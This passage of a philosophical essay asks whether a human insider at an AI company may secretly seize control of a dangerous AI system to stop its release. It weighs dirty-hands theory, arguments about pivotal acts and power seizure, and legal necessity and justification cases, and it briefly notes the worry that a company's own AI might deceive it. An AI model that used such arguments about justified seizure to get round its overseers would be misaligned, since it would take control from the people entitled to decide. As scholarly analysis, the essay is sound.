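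Thomas Hobbes suggests an answer to this. As Coady explains, he thought that we need not follow moral rules when doing so would lead to our own certain ruin, because the rules exist to preserve us. Coady finds this most plausible for obligations that depend on agreement, and much less plausible for others. The insider's duties to an employer depend on agreement, and on some theories so does the duty to obey the law. It would be odd if people had agreed to a rule that required them all to die. Hobbes's argument would not help an insider who killed an innocent colleague, because the duty not to kill doesn't depend on agreement.

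### How the idea of dirty hands makes necessity look common

Coady argues that the idea of dirty hands makes it too easy to believe that a terrible act is necessary, though he doesn't claim to have settled whether there are absolute prohibitions. He asks what sort of necessity defenders of the idea have in mind. British leaders could have refused to bomb German cities, and before the war their declared policy was not to. People who say they "had to" do something often mean that they thought it was worth doing. An insider who tells colleagues "I had no choice" is hiding a judgment that they are entitled to question.

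He also thinks writers see dirty hands in too many cases. A prime minister who gives a post to a competent member of another party to hold a coalition together may disappoint a better-qualified friend, but does nothing immoral. If we use "dirty hands" for both this and torture, we may start to think of torture as an ordinary burden of office.

Philosophers' examples make the problem worse. They usually give someone exactly two options, fixed by circumstances nobody can change, and philosophers then apply the conclusion to politicians in general. Coady points out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 some intellectuals readily accepted torture in emergencies that often fell far short of supreme ones. Henry Shue, who had always opposed torture, allowed in the 1970s that it might be permissible in extreme cases, but by 2006 he had changed his mind and called such cases "dreamland". Bob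 Brecher reached the same practical conclusion on purely consequentialist grounds. Anscombe suspected in the 1950s that asking people what they would do in an improbable emergency makes them readier to agree to bad acts, or to praise people who commit them, when there is no emergency.

This is an uncomfortable criticism of the running case. Version A stipulates that the danger is real and that only the seizure will prevent it, and someone who thinks about it for long enough may begin to see real situations as version A. Real insiders will have more than two options, though they may need some imagination to see them.

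Coady suggests a test for claims of necessity. Politicians who inherit an unjust war may have to continue it for a while if ending it immediately would make things worse. He thinks they must then try to change the conditions that trapped them, for instance by removing belligerent officials or rethinking alliances. If they don't, their plea of necessity "should ring hollow". We could similarly ask whether an insider tried to create a lawful way to stop a dangerous release before they needed one, and whether they now support rules that would make another seizure unnecessary. The insider in version D is likely to fail the second part of this test, because such rules would limit their own power.

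The reply is that an idea can be open to abuse and still apply to some cases. Coady shows that leaders will claim necessity more often than it exists, which is a good reason to distrust an insider who claims it. But in version A the necessity exists, whether or not other people have lied about theirs. His criticism therefore counts heavily against the insiders in versions B, C and D. It also gives the insider in version A a reason to look harder for alternatives, but if that insider has looked and there really are none, it doesn't show that they acted wrongly.

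### Why the insider should doubt their own judgment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose definition of a pivotal act appears earlier, also wrote one of the best-known arguments against seizing power for good reasons, the 2008 post *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He suggests that humans evolved to start revolutions in the sincere belief that they are morally better than the corrupt people in charge, and then to use the power for themselves. On his account, the behaviour evolved because ancestors who acted this way left more descendants, so revolutionaries don't plan to abuse power and feel that they are acting altruistically.

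He compares this to running a program on a faulty computer, or "corrupted hardware". If people tend to feel that taking power would be good for everyone whether or not that's true, then the feeling isn't much evidence for it. He proposes the rule "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe". He notes that someone could agree to a rule against taking power when it merely *seems* beneficial and then insist that in their case it really is. So the rule has to forbid seizing power even when it would do good.

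As an invented example, suppose that insiders consider taking control on 100,000 occasions, and that in 100 of them the danger is real and taking control is the only remedy. Suppose also that 90% of the insiders who face a real danger become convinced of it, and so do 5% of those who don't. Then 90 insiders are convinced and right, while 4,995 are convinced and wrong, so less than 2% of the convinced insiders are right. If they all took control, and only one in fifty of the mistaken seizures led to a disaster of the same size, they would cause about 100 disasters and prevent at most 90.

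The result depends almost entirely on how often people wrongly convince themselves. If insiders who showed their evidence to independent experts made this mistake only once in 10,000 times, there would be about 10 mistaken seizures, compared with the 90. So Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against an insider who has planned alone and in secret, and weaker against one whose conclusion has survived criticism from people who had nothing to gain from it. It is also weaker if the insider gives up control once the release is stopped, because Yudkowsky describes a bias towards keeping power.

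This argument threatens the insider's excuse as well as their justification. Many people who work on AI safety have come across these ideas, and the post has continued to circulate. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, linked to it in posts condemning fraud for good causes. An insider who knew that people in their position usually deceive themselves, and went ahead without consulting anyone, can hardly claim the mistake surprised them.

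One commenter on the post questioned whether people in power are more corrupt than everyone else, and Yudkowsky doesn't offer much evidence that they are. The rule could still hold without his evolutionary story, since it depends only on the fact that people often misjudge how much good they would do with power.

A more serious difficulty is that a rule can be wise in general and wrong in a particular case. Yudkowsky accepts this. He imagines someone who refuses to say whether they would kill one innocent person to save five, on the ground that no human could be certain enough of the facts, and says this answer "seems like a dodge". He thinks prohibitions like the one on killing are rules for beings who know their judgment is unreliable, not ultimate moral truths, and that a society of AI systems with well-calibrated judgment might not need them. He still calls his position consequentialism.

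If the rule exists to prevent disasters, following it in version A defeats its purpose. A rule-utilitarian might add an exception for catastrophes, and in most areas of life this would leave the rule largely intact, because catastrophes are rare. At an AI company the exception might leave little of the rule, because the staff most tempted to take control already expect a catastrophe. A strict rule may be the best one to teach and enforce even though an insider in version A would do better to break it.

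In version A, this reply succeeds as far as the act is concerned, but it doesn't clear every insider. A doctor who guesses at a diagnosis without doing the tests has treated the patient badly, even if the guess is correct. Similarly, an insider who took control on a private conviction and turned out to be right may have done what needed doing and still be to blame for how they decided to do it. In versions B and C the reply fails, because those are the cases that the rule exists to prevent.

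### The harm of planning it

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Andrew Critch argues that planning a pivotal act would cause problems well before anyone carried it out. An organisation that planned for years to stop its competitors by force would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions would not want to work with it. As it grew, its members would know each other less well and start to suspect that anyone with ordinary opinions might betray the plan. If it acquired powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it before rivals could respond. Staff who left would take word of the plan with them, and frightened competitors would hurry and take more risks.

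An insider acting alone doesn't have to recruit anybody, but some of these harms would still follow. Someone secretly preparing to take control has a reason to stop raising objections openly, because they might lose their access if they became known as a troublemaker. If colleagues found out about one safety researcher's plan, they might stop trusting the others, and the company might give all of them less access. The next warning about a dangerous system would then be less likely to reach anyone who could act on it lawfully.

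Critch thinks humanity should have some way to shut down AI that is out of control, so he isn't an absolutist, but he objects to AI companies being the ones who plan to do it. He is particularly worried about a company relying on its own AI for this, because the AI might be deceiving it. His rule, "it matters who does things", condemns the insider's seizure for a reason unrelated to the quality of their evidence. Unlike a public body with the power to stop a release, the insider wouldn't answer to other people.

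In version A, though, no public body will act in time. Critch's advice is good for people who still have years to build something better, but it doesn't help an insider decide what to do on the night before the release. The harms of planning don't show that the act itself is wrong either, because an insider who first thought of taking control that night would have caused none of them. That insider would also have had the least time to find out whether they were mistaken.

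## Does a justified act leave something owed to its victims?

Suppose the insider in version A has looked for a lawful remedy, found none, and stopped the release. Hare and Walzer would both say the insider ought to have done it and that a decent person would feel terrible afterwards. Walzer would also say the insider is guilty of a wrong. His opponents argue that this is impossible, relying on little more than the logic of the word "ought".

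### The argument from logic

The argument gives the insider two duties and derives a contradiction from them:

1. The insider ought to prevent the catastrophe.
2. The insider ought to keep faith with the colleagues, which means not deceiving them or shutting them out.
3. The insider cannot do both.
4. Anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both.
5. So the insider ought to do both.
6. Anyone who ought to do something can do it.
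7. So it is not true that the insider ought to do both.

Steps 5 and 7 contradict each other, so one of the assumptions must be false. In version A the insider cannot do both, so the false assumption must be one of the two duties, the rule in step 4 that duties combine (agglomeration), or the principle in step 6 that "ought" implies "can". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* reports that opponents of dilemmas have generally thought such principles true simply because of what the words mean. They conclude that nobody ever has two duties that cannot both be fulfilled. On their view, the insider in version A did not, in the end, have a duty to keep faith with the colleagues.

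Bernard Williams's *Ethical Consistency* (1965) rejects the rule that if I ought to do each of two things, I ought to do both. He thought that a conflict between duties is more like a conflict between desires than one between beliefs. If two of my beliefs conflict, at least one is false, and I have no reason to keep it once I find out which. But I can act on one of two conflicting desires and still want the other. According to Beirlaen's *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (2011), Williams pointed out that people whose duties conflict believe they ought to do each thing, and could do either if the other were not in the way, but don't believe they ought to do both. His example is Agamemnon, whom a seer tells to sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. As a commander he ought to further the expedition, as a father he ought not to kill her, and only the circumstances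 prevent him from doing both.

Beirlaen agrees with Williams about the conflict but thinks his remedy goes too far, because we need to combine duties all the time. Suppose the law requires Smith either to fight in the army or to do some other service, and that Smith, a pacifist, ought not to fight. We can conclude that he ought to do the other service only by combining the two duties. Beirlaen proposes that duties combine only when the person can carry out both. This keeps the conclusion about Smith and removes the contradiction about the insider. An opponent could reply that he designed the restriction to fit the disputed cases, but anyone who believes that "ought" implies "can" already has a reason not to combine duties that nobody could fulfil together.

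A second argument against Williams doesn't combine duties. Its premises are that no act is both obligatory and forbidden, and that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever doing it makes unavoidable. The insider ought to prevent the catastrophe and can't do so without breaking faith with the colleagues, so breaking faith is obligatory, although the other duty forbids it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dilemmas presents this as the stronger argument because its principles are harder to give up.

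Defenders of dilemmas usually reject the second principle. The Good Samaritan paradox is one reason to doubt principles like it. You ought to help a man whom robbers have injured, and you can't help an injured man unless there is one, but it doesn't follow that there ought to be an injured man. Similarly, the insider could say that they ought to stop the release, which involves deceiving people, without agreeing that they ought to deceive people. This sounds a little evasive, because the insider chooses the deception, whereas the Samaritan has nothing to do with the robbery.

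### Marcus, Stocker and Foot

Ruth Marcus argues in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that duties can conflict even when the principles behind them are consistent. She imagines a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. These rules conflict when a red ace meets a black two, but the cards might fall so that this never happens, and the players could then follow both rules throughout the game. For Marcus, rules are consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances in that world. "Prevent catastrophes" and "don't deceive your colleagues" easily pass this test.

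Marcus's definition leaves every step of both arguments in place, so people who accept all the principles still have to deny one of the insider's duties. But it does show that the insider can believe in both duties without being confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry remarks that this is no comfort to someone who faces the conflict. A defence lawyer has to keep a client's secrets and also be candid with the court. If the client lies on oath, it doesn't help the lawyer to know that in some other world clients tell the truth. Marcus also suggests that we should arrange our lives and institutions so that such conflicts seldom arise. An AI company could do this by giving somebody the authority to stop a release.

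The philosopher Michael Stocker rejects the principle that "ought" implies "can". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dirty hands explains, he allows for "impossible oughts", which still have moral weight although nobody can act on them. A familiar example is a man who has lost all his money but still ought to repay what he borrowed. Stocker also thinks some judgments about acts are not meant to guide action. So once it is clear that the insider has to stop the release, the duty to keep faith no longer guides them, but we can still use it to judge what they did.

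Stocker's *Dirty Hands and Ordinary Life* (1989) develops this into a theory of "double counting". The harm to the colleagues counts once when the insider decides what to do, and preventing the catastrophe outweighs it. It counts again afterwards, as something bad that the insider has reason to regret. Stocker believes that people do this constantly in ordinary moral thinking. Deciding what to do and judging what one has done are different activities, and a harm may matter to both, though a critic might object that the insider already took the harm into account in the decision.

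Philippa Foot accepts that people may have something to regret after a justified act, but she rejects the claim that they faced a moral dilemma. In *Moral Realism and Moral Dilemma* (1983), she distinguishes two uses of "ought". We can use it to state a duty, such as the duty to keep a promise, or to state which act is morally best, all things considered. Duties can conflict and remain in force, so people who rightly break a promise may still have something to regret. But if breaking the promise was best, keeping it can't also have been best. On this view, the insider in version A did nothing wrong, though they left a real duty to the colleagues unfulfilled. Foot also denies that someone's regret shows that they ought to have acted differently.

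Foot's distinction gives Walzer a way to escape both arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dirty hands warns against treating dirty hands as a strict dilemma, in which morality counts equally against both options. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother faces such a dilemma when a Nazi guard makes her choose which of her two children will die. In Walzer's examples, it is plain which option to take. So he can agree that the insider ought, all things considered, to take control, and add only that there is more to say about the act. Eggert (2023) takes this approach in *Dirty Hands Defended*, arguing that an act can be permissible all things considered and still be a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong in some respect and that stronger reasons outweigh this wrong without removing it.

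Logic therefore doesn't refute Walzer, but to stay consistent he has to make a claim that Nielsen can partly accept. Nielsen never denied a strong moral reason not to deceive the colleagues. He and Walzer disagree about whether acting against that reason makes the insider guilty, merely sorry, or indebted.

### What the insider should feel

Williams and Marcus also argued from feelings such as guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with a student whom Jean-Paul Sartre described. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the student was torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who had nobody else. Whichever he chose, he would feel guilty about not choosing the other, and his guilt would be appropriate. If guilt is appropriate only when a person has done wrong, he would do wrong either way.

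Opponents reply that this argument assumes its conclusion. Everybody agrees that the student should feel bad, but remorse and guilt include the belief that one has done wrong, and regret doesn't. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will bitterly regret the pain she causes, but she won't think she should have left him to die. To insist that the student should feel remorse rather than regret, we would already have to know that he has done wrong. The intensity of the feeling doesn't distinguish the two, since regret can be overwhelming and remorse can be mild.

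Williams later described a feeling between ordinary regret and remorse, which he called agent-regret. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel differently from anyone who only saw the accident, because he did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has a similar case, in which a careful driver named Bill kills seven-year-old Johnny, who has skidded on his sled under Bill's car. Bill isn't to blame. But suppose he said that it was a terrible thing, that it certainly wasn't his fault, and that he owed the boy's parents no apology. Even if he were right, we would wonder about a person who could be so detached.

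Agent-regret doesn't suit the insider very well, because the insider deceived people on purpose, while the drivers killed by accident. Nick and de Wijze describe de Wijze's proposal that people with dirty hands should feel "tragic-remorse", which combines remorse for violating an important moral value with recognition that circumstances made the violation necessary. Ordinary remorse would wrongly suggest that the act was unjustified, and agent-regret would suggest that the person merely happened to cause the harm. Tragic-remorse also prompts people to explain themselves to those affected and to repair as much of the harm as they can.

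De Wijze reserves tragic-remorse for people whom the evil projects of others have forced to act. This condition fits a leader dealing with terrorists, but in version A the company may have made an honest mistake about a dangerous system. The insider would then have deceived colleagues who were doing their best. It would be odd if that made remorse less fitting, so anyone applying the idea to the insider should probably drop the condition.

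Whatever we call it, the feeling doesn't show whether the insider did wrong. De Wijze thinks tragic-remorse is appropriate because a moral violation has taken place, so we need to establish the violation some other way. Some of the literature that Nick and de Wijze survey is about the distress itself, and compares it to the moral injury of people who feel they can no longer live up to their own idea of a good person. An innocent insider could suffer this way, and might need help more than forgiveness.

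### The cabin and the dock

Debts are easier to check than feelings, because the people harmed can say what they have lost. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978), the philosopher Joel Feinberg imagines a backpacker caught in a mountain blizzard. She breaks a window to get into a locked cabin and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. The lost climber whom the Canadian court discussed did much the same, but the court only excused him, whereas Feinberg thinks the backpacker is justified. He still thinks she has infringed the owner's rights and should pay for what she used.

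Judith Thomson's *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977) distinguishes infringing a right, which is acting against it, from violating it, which is acting against it wrongly. In her example, a child will die without a drug, and the only available supply is in a locked box on the porch of someone who is out of town. Thomson thinks that we may break open the box, and that we would then owe the owner something. She argues that if the owner's right had vanished in the emergency, it would be hard to understand why we owe anything.

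The Minnesota Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). In November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at a dock in Duluth during a storm with fifty-mile-an-hour winds. Leaving was unsafe, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes whenever they wore out or broke. The waves threw the ship against the dock and caused damage that the jury valued at $500. The court agreed that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowners pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. The judges said the owners would have owed nothing if the ropes had broken without anyone's fault and the ship had drifted into another dock.

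The insider's seizure resembles the crew's decision to keep replacing the ropes. The insider knowingly harms the colleagues by using their work, access and trust to prevent something worse, so it is reasonable to think the insider owes them something even if the seizure was right.

One objection is that the cabin owner never had a right to keep out people who would otherwise freeze to death. On this view, which Eggert calls specificationist, rights have exceptions built into them, so the backpacker infringes no right. A specificationist can still explain why the backpacker should pay, perhaps by saying that it is unfair to save yourself and leave someone else with the bill. Two judges in *Vincent* thought that no payment was owed. In the dissenting opinion, Judge Lewis argued that a dock owner who contracts to let ships moor there accepts the risk that a storm will trap one.

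We can also want to make things up to people who have no claim against us. Simon Blackburn, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, gives the example of a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda. A decent coach will encourage Belinda and give her some tips, but she can't demand them, whereas the cabin owner can send the backpacker a bill. The colleagues seem more like the cabin owner, because the insider took something that was theirs.

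It is less clear who should compensate the victims. The backpacker and the shipowners saved themselves or their property, but the insider saves everyone, including the colleagues. Courts sometimes treat such cases differently. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court ruled against the occupants of a house that San Francisco's chief magistrate, Geary, had blown up to stop a fire from spreading. They had sued him for the goods they could have rescued if he had waited. It would have been unfair to make Geary pay personally for protecting the whole city, though it may also have been unfair to leave the occupants with the loss. In version A, the fairest answer would be for the public to compensate the colleagues and for the insider to provide what only the insider can, such as an honest account of what happened.

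### Whether a debt proves guilt

Walzer can't use these debts to show that the insider is guilty. The court in *Vincent* found that the crew had behaved as they should, but still made the owners pay. Few people think the backpacker ought to feel guilty for surviving, as long as she leaves a note and some money. A debt can arise without any wrongdoing, because it means only that one person has borne a loss that somebody else should bear. Debts and guilt often occur together because most people who take or damage others' property have no good reason to.

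The reverse is also true. Paying doesn't remove guilt, or else a rich burglar could buy innocence by leaving a cheque.

Walzer's defenders therefore need a further reason to say that the insider is guilty. Eggert points out that the people harmed in dirty-hands cases have neither given up their rights nor done anything to lose them. They can complain about how the insider treated *them*, not only about the outcome. She thinks that this complaint still holds even though the act was justified, and that the insider may acquire duties to put things right. This is a good reason to say that the insider wronged the colleagues, but it isn't obviously a reason to say that the insider is guilty, because a person might wrong someone, in the sense of leaving a valid claim unmet, without deserving blame.

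Cristina Roadevin tries to make sense of this with her idea of "no-fault forgiveness", which Nick and de Wijze describe. The colleagues would disapprove of the deception but recognise that the insider had also done something good, perhaps even admirable. The insider could then ask for forgiveness without pretending to wish they had acted differently. Peter Digeser objects that forgiving politicians in these cases would make it too easy for them to present immoral acts as necessary, and he recommends that citizens keep their distance and remain suspicious. His worry applies to insiders too, especially as the colleagues may never be certain they are dealing with version A.

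Lisa Tessman offers a stronger argument for guilt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dilemmas, she distinguishes moral requirements that are negotiable, because some other good can make up for breaking them, from those that are not. Breaking a non-negotiable requirement inflicts a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit to anybody can counterbalance. If two such requirements conflict, the person will fail morally whatever they do. On this account, an insider who killed an innocent colleague to save humanity would have committed a moral failure that saving humanity could not make up for, but letting everybody die would also have been a failure.

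Tessman's account is persuasive about killing, but it may describe only how terrible the loss is. Bill can't repay Johnny's parents either, and he isn't guilty. Her critics can say that some losses are beyond repair, and that someone who rightly causes one should grieve over it for life but isn't guilty. Even if Tessman is right about killing, the seizure in version A mostly breaks negotiable requirements. The colleagues could get their work back, and most of them would rather be deceived than die.

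There is a strong case that the insider in version A has debts, a fairly good case that they have wronged the colleagues, and a much weaker case that they are guilty. Someone who believes that doing wrong always involves guilt will not accept that the insider wronged the colleagues without being guilty, which may be why the arguments rarely change anyone's mind.

### What the insider would owe

The insider's most urgent obligation is to give back control. The backpacker may stay in the cabin only until the storm is over. Similarly, the emergency justifies the insider's control only until someone with lawful authority can keep the danger contained. The insider need not return everything to the managers who approved the release, and could hand control to a regulator or a court instead. They should accept the result even if they would have handled the next decision better.

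The insider also owes an explanation, with the evidence. Colleagues are entitled to know which of the insider's statements were lies, partly so that they can stop wondering about the rest. If the company blamed an innocent person for helping, the insider should clear that person's name. The public needs enough information to find out whether the danger was real. If some evidence would be dangerous to publish, independent experts could examine it in private, provided the insider doesn't choose them.

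An insider has a weak case for keeping the act secret. Nick and de Wijze describe Richard Bellamy's view that politicians with dirty hands should wear "clean gloves" and not tell the public, because citizens might lose faith in liberal democracy if they saw how far it falls short of its ideals. An insider might similarly argue that the truth would destroy public trust in AI companies or cause a panic. But Bellamy's politician commits a second wrong by preventing citizens from holding him to account, which Dennis Thompson calls having "doubly dirty hands". The insider has even less reason to keep the secret, since voters can still remove the politician for other reasons, while a secret insider answers to nobody. Silence is also what the insider in version D would want.

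Compensation should cover lost pay, ruined projects and the cost of finding another job. Shareholders might claim the profits they expected from the release, but in version A that claim is weak because the release would have killed the customers. They have a better claim for damage the insider did not need to cause.

The colleagues made friends with someone who was planning to deceive them, and compensation won't restore their confidence in their own judgment of people. An apology may help, but the insider would do the same again. The apology therefore has to be for the harm to the colleagues and not for the decision, which is an awkward distinction to explain to someone who is angry.

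The public has permanently lost its say in whether to stop the release. The insider can help people decide what happens next, but nobody can now find out whether they would have stopped the release themselves, given the evidence. This loss matters even if they would have made the same choice. Someone who casts your vote without asking wrongs you, even if they guess your preference correctly. The insider might reply that people killed in the catastrophe would have had no say in anything, so the seizure is why the public has any say in its future. That is a strong justification for stopping the release, but it does not justify deciding for the public what should happen afterwards.

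The same debts arise in other versions. The colleagues in version B lost as much as those in version A and gained nothing from it, so they deserve at least as much compensation, even if the insider's mistake was reasonable.

### How people judge those who sacrifice a few to save many

In *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016), Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett ran five studies of how people see somebody who would harm one person to save several. Participants learned how another person had judged moral dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma of this kind, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Participants saw people who rejected such killings as more moral and trustworthy, preferred them as partners, and trusted them more in economic games, where participants decided how much money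 to hand over in the hope that the other person would return a fair share.

Everett, Nadira Faber and colleagues (2018) found the same preference in four studies with 2,086 participants, reported in *The Costs of Being Consequentialist*. They also separated two parts of utilitarian thinking, the willingness to harm some people for the sake of others and the belief that everyone's welfare matters equally. The preference against people who accepted the harm was robust, but it was weaker against people who cared about everyone equally.

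*Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders During a Global Health Crisis* (2021), by Everett, Clara Colombatto and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment on trust in political leaders, with 23,929 participants in 22 countries. They considered leaders who took different sides in dilemmas about the COVID-19 pandemic, such as whether to give younger patients priority for scarce ventilators. Of the participants, 17,591 rated their trust in the leaders, and 12,638 completed a task that measured trust through behaviour. On both measures, leaders lost trust by endorsing harm to some people to save more, and gained it by endorsing equal concern for everyone. An insider who took control to protect the whole world might therefore lose trust because of the method, even while gaining some for the aim.

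These experiments measure trust in the person, which is different from approval of the act. *When It Takes a Bad Person to Do the Right Thing* (Eric Uhlmann, Luke Zhu and David Tannenbaum, 2013) looked at both. In its first study, participants judged that throwing a dying man overboard to keep a lifeboat from sinking was the morally correct choice, but thought badly of the character and motives of the people who did it. In two others, a hospital administrator bought equipment the hospital needed instead of funding an expensive operation for one child. Participants thought the decision praiseworthy but the administrator lacking in empathy.

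This looks a lot like Walzer's view, since the participants approved of the act and still held something against the agent. But it shows only what people expect of such agents, and popular opinion could be mistaken about guilt, as it has been about many other things. The participants were also mostly judging strangers on the basis of one decision or opinion, and many of the cases involved killing someone or letting them die, which is much worse than locking them out.

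Everett, Pizarro and Crockett suggest that people prefer partners who treat certain acts as simply wrong, because such partners are safer to cooperate with. Hare could accept this and count it as another reason to bring people up with firm principles. If the explanation is right, people would be wary of the insider in version A whether or not the insider had done anything wrong. Colleagues who agreed that the seizure had saved their lives might still sensibly prefer not to work with someone who had shown that they would deceive them for a good enough reason.

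## Mistaken beliefs, mixed motives and self-made emergencies

Few people who took control of an AI system to prevent a catastrophe would be in version A. Some would be wrong about the danger. Others would be right but would mainly want the power, and many would have helped build the system they feared. How we judge them depends on what makes an act justified, and criminal law theorists disagree about whether that is the facts, the agent's grounds for believing them, or the agent's reasons for acting.

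### The facts or the grounds

In 1962 New York's highest court ruled on a man named Young, who had gone to the aid of a teenage boy he saw struggling with two men. The men were plain-clothes police officers making a lawful arrest. The court held that people who go to the aid of others do so at their own peril. The state legislature later allowed people to use force against what they reasonably believe is an unlawful attack on someone else. Like Young, the insider in version B tries to protect other people from a danger that doesn't exist.

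The criminal law theorist Kent Greenawalt thinks that Young was justified and deserves praise, and that we would want others to do the same. *Justification and Excuse, Wrongdoing and Culpability* (1999), by the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, sets out his theory and then argues against it. Greenawalt holds that an act is justified, or "warranted", if the person had good reasons for it at the time. Suppose a woman shoots at a man circling her house because she reasonably believes he has come to kill her, but he is there to read the meter. On Greenawalt's view she is justified, and the meter-reader is justified in shooting back because he is innocent.

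Fletcher objects to this result because, as Schopp explains, he thinks the law exists partly to prevent violence and should not give both sides in a fight the right to go on fighting. He would therefore excuse people who make reasonable mistakes but not justify them. Greenawalt accepts that two people in conflict can both be justified, so on his theory the insider in version B and the police who come to remove them could both be acting rightly.

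Hurd argues that an act is justified if our best moral theory permits it, whatever the agent believes. The agent's beliefs determine only whether they are to blame. She thinks Greenawalt's test is circular if it stands alone, because someone who reasonably believes an act to be justified must have some idea of what "justified" means, and the test can't supply one. Greenawalt could avoid the circularity by saying that an act is justified if it would be right if the facts were as the agent reasonably believes. But he would then be relying on an account of which acts are right given the facts, and Hurd argues that this is the account we try to follow. An insider deciding what to do looks for evidence about whether the release will kill people, and cares whether their beliefs are reasonable because they want to get that right.

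Under Hurd's theory, we judge the act and the person separately, so there are four possible combinations. In version A, the act is right and the insider is blameless. The act is wrong in both B and C, but the insider is to blame only in C. Version D comes close to the fourth combination, a right act by someone who deserves blame, though it needs more careful treatment.

Hurd counts the value of having legal institutions among the facts that make an act right. An innocent person may therefore do wrong by resisting arrest when they could clear their name in court, unless the process carries a serious risk of wrongly convicting them. Similarly, even if the insider is right that the system is dangerous, the seizure might be wrong if the system would do only moderate damage, because there is value in leaving such decisions to lawful authorities. In version A the stakes are too high for this to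 change the answer.

Part of the disagreement may be about words. Marcia Baron's *Justifications and Excuses* (2004) links the disagreement to whether we see justification as belonging to acts or to the people who do them. It is natural to say that the insider in version B "was justified in acting", but less natural to say that shutting everyone out for nothing was the right thing to do. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Re'em Segev similarly holds that the question "was it really justified?" is ambiguous.

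### The constable who was right by accident

The opposite case came before the English courts in *R v Dadson* (1850). Dadson, a constable guarding a wood from thieves, saw a man named Waters carrying off stolen wood and shot him in the leg when he ran away. The law allowed constables to shoot escaping felons, but stealing wood was a felony only for someone with two previous convictions. Waters had them. According to the report quoted in *Unwitting Justification* (Westen 2018), Dadson was not justified in firing because he did not know about the convictions that made Waters a felon.

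Hurd and Paul Robinson would have decided the case differently. On their view, if the law permits people to shoot escaping felons and Waters was one, then Dadson did something permitted. He can still deserve punishment, because he was willing to shoot a man he had no right to shoot as far as he knew. They would treat him like someone who tries to commit a crime and fails. In *Competing Theories of Justification* (1996), Robinson adds that the law can tell people more clearly what they may do if it separates rules about conduct from judgments about reasons.

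Gardner, in *Justifications and Reasons*, defends the court. He thinks an act is justified only if there was a good enough reason for it and the agent acted for that reason. Reasons against an act count whether or not the agent notices them, but a reason in favour helps only someone who acted on it. If Dadson tells us that Waters was a felon, he will still have to give some other reason for firing, such as that Waters was getting away with the wood. If that reason is good enough, he doesn't need the felony, and if it isn't, the felony can't help him because it played no part in his decision.

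Critics of the *Dadson* ruling ask why stopping a criminal should be less right because the person who did it did not know of the crime. Gardner can agree that it was good that somebody stopped Waters. He denies only that Dadson can use this as his justification.

Gardner contrasts *Dadson* with *R v Deller* (1952). Deller sold a car after telling the buyer that nobody else had a claim on it. He thought he was lying, but the earlier claim turned out to be legally void, so he had told the truth. His dishonest motive didn't matter, because he needed no defence. Similarly, if the company's rules already gave an insider authority to take over the system in an emergency, taking it over would not be a seizure, even if they had never read the rules and only wanted power. Their motive would matter if they did something the law forbids and had to plead the danger in their defence.

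### The four versions compared

The three theories agree about the careful insider who is right and the careless one who is wrong, but disagree about the other two.

| | Justified by the facts | Justified by reasonable grounds | Justified by good reasons the agent acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** real danger, careful insider | Justified | Justified | Justified |
| **B:** no danger, reasonable belief | Wrong but excused | Justified | Wrong but excused |
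| **C:** no danger, careless belief | Wrong and blameworthy | Wrong and blameworthy | Wrong and blameworthy |
| **D:** real danger, insider wants power | Justified, though the insider may be punishable for an attempt | Justified if reasonable belief is enough | Not justified |

Gardner agrees with Hurd that the insider in version B needs an excuse, and he explains why they have one. A person who makes a reasonable mistake can't justify the act but can justify their belief that it was justified. The insider in version C can't justify the act or the belief. A belief is reasonable only if there is a good enough reason to hold it and the person holds it for that reason, which is why gullible and prejudiced people have no excuse for what they do because of their gullibility or prejudice.

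How to judge version D depends on what the insider knew. Hurd's examples of blameworthy people who do right, such as a killer who doesn't realise that her victim is about to shoot her, all involve ignorance. An insider who seizes power without suspecting any danger is like that killer or like Dadson, so Hurd would let courts punish this insider for an attempt. But another insider may know that the release would kill everyone and act only because the emergency is a good opportunity to seize power. This second insider isn't trying to do something wrong, as Hurd defines it, because they know that the facts permit the act, so an attempt charge doesn't seem to cover them.

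A rule based only on what the agent knew would justify some people who act from bad motives. Schopp describes a man who learns of facts that would entitle him to shoot somebody, doesn't care about them, and fires because he has long hated the victim. Greenawalt's theory has a similar difficulty. It justifies someone who knows of the danger but acts to gain power if reasonable belief is enough, but not if the act has to be based on good reasons, as some of his wording suggests.

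Gardner's theory looks better here, but Fletcher's critics are right that it can seem strange to say that someone who saved the world acted without justification. It may seem less strange if we separate stopping the release from what the person does afterward. If the insider in version D stops the release and then keeps control, then under all three theories they are wrong to keep it, and most of what we fear from such a person happens at that stage. If they stop the release and immediately hand everything back, the only objection left is to their character, and the facts theory may be right that the act itself was fine.

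### Mixed motives and lucky guesses

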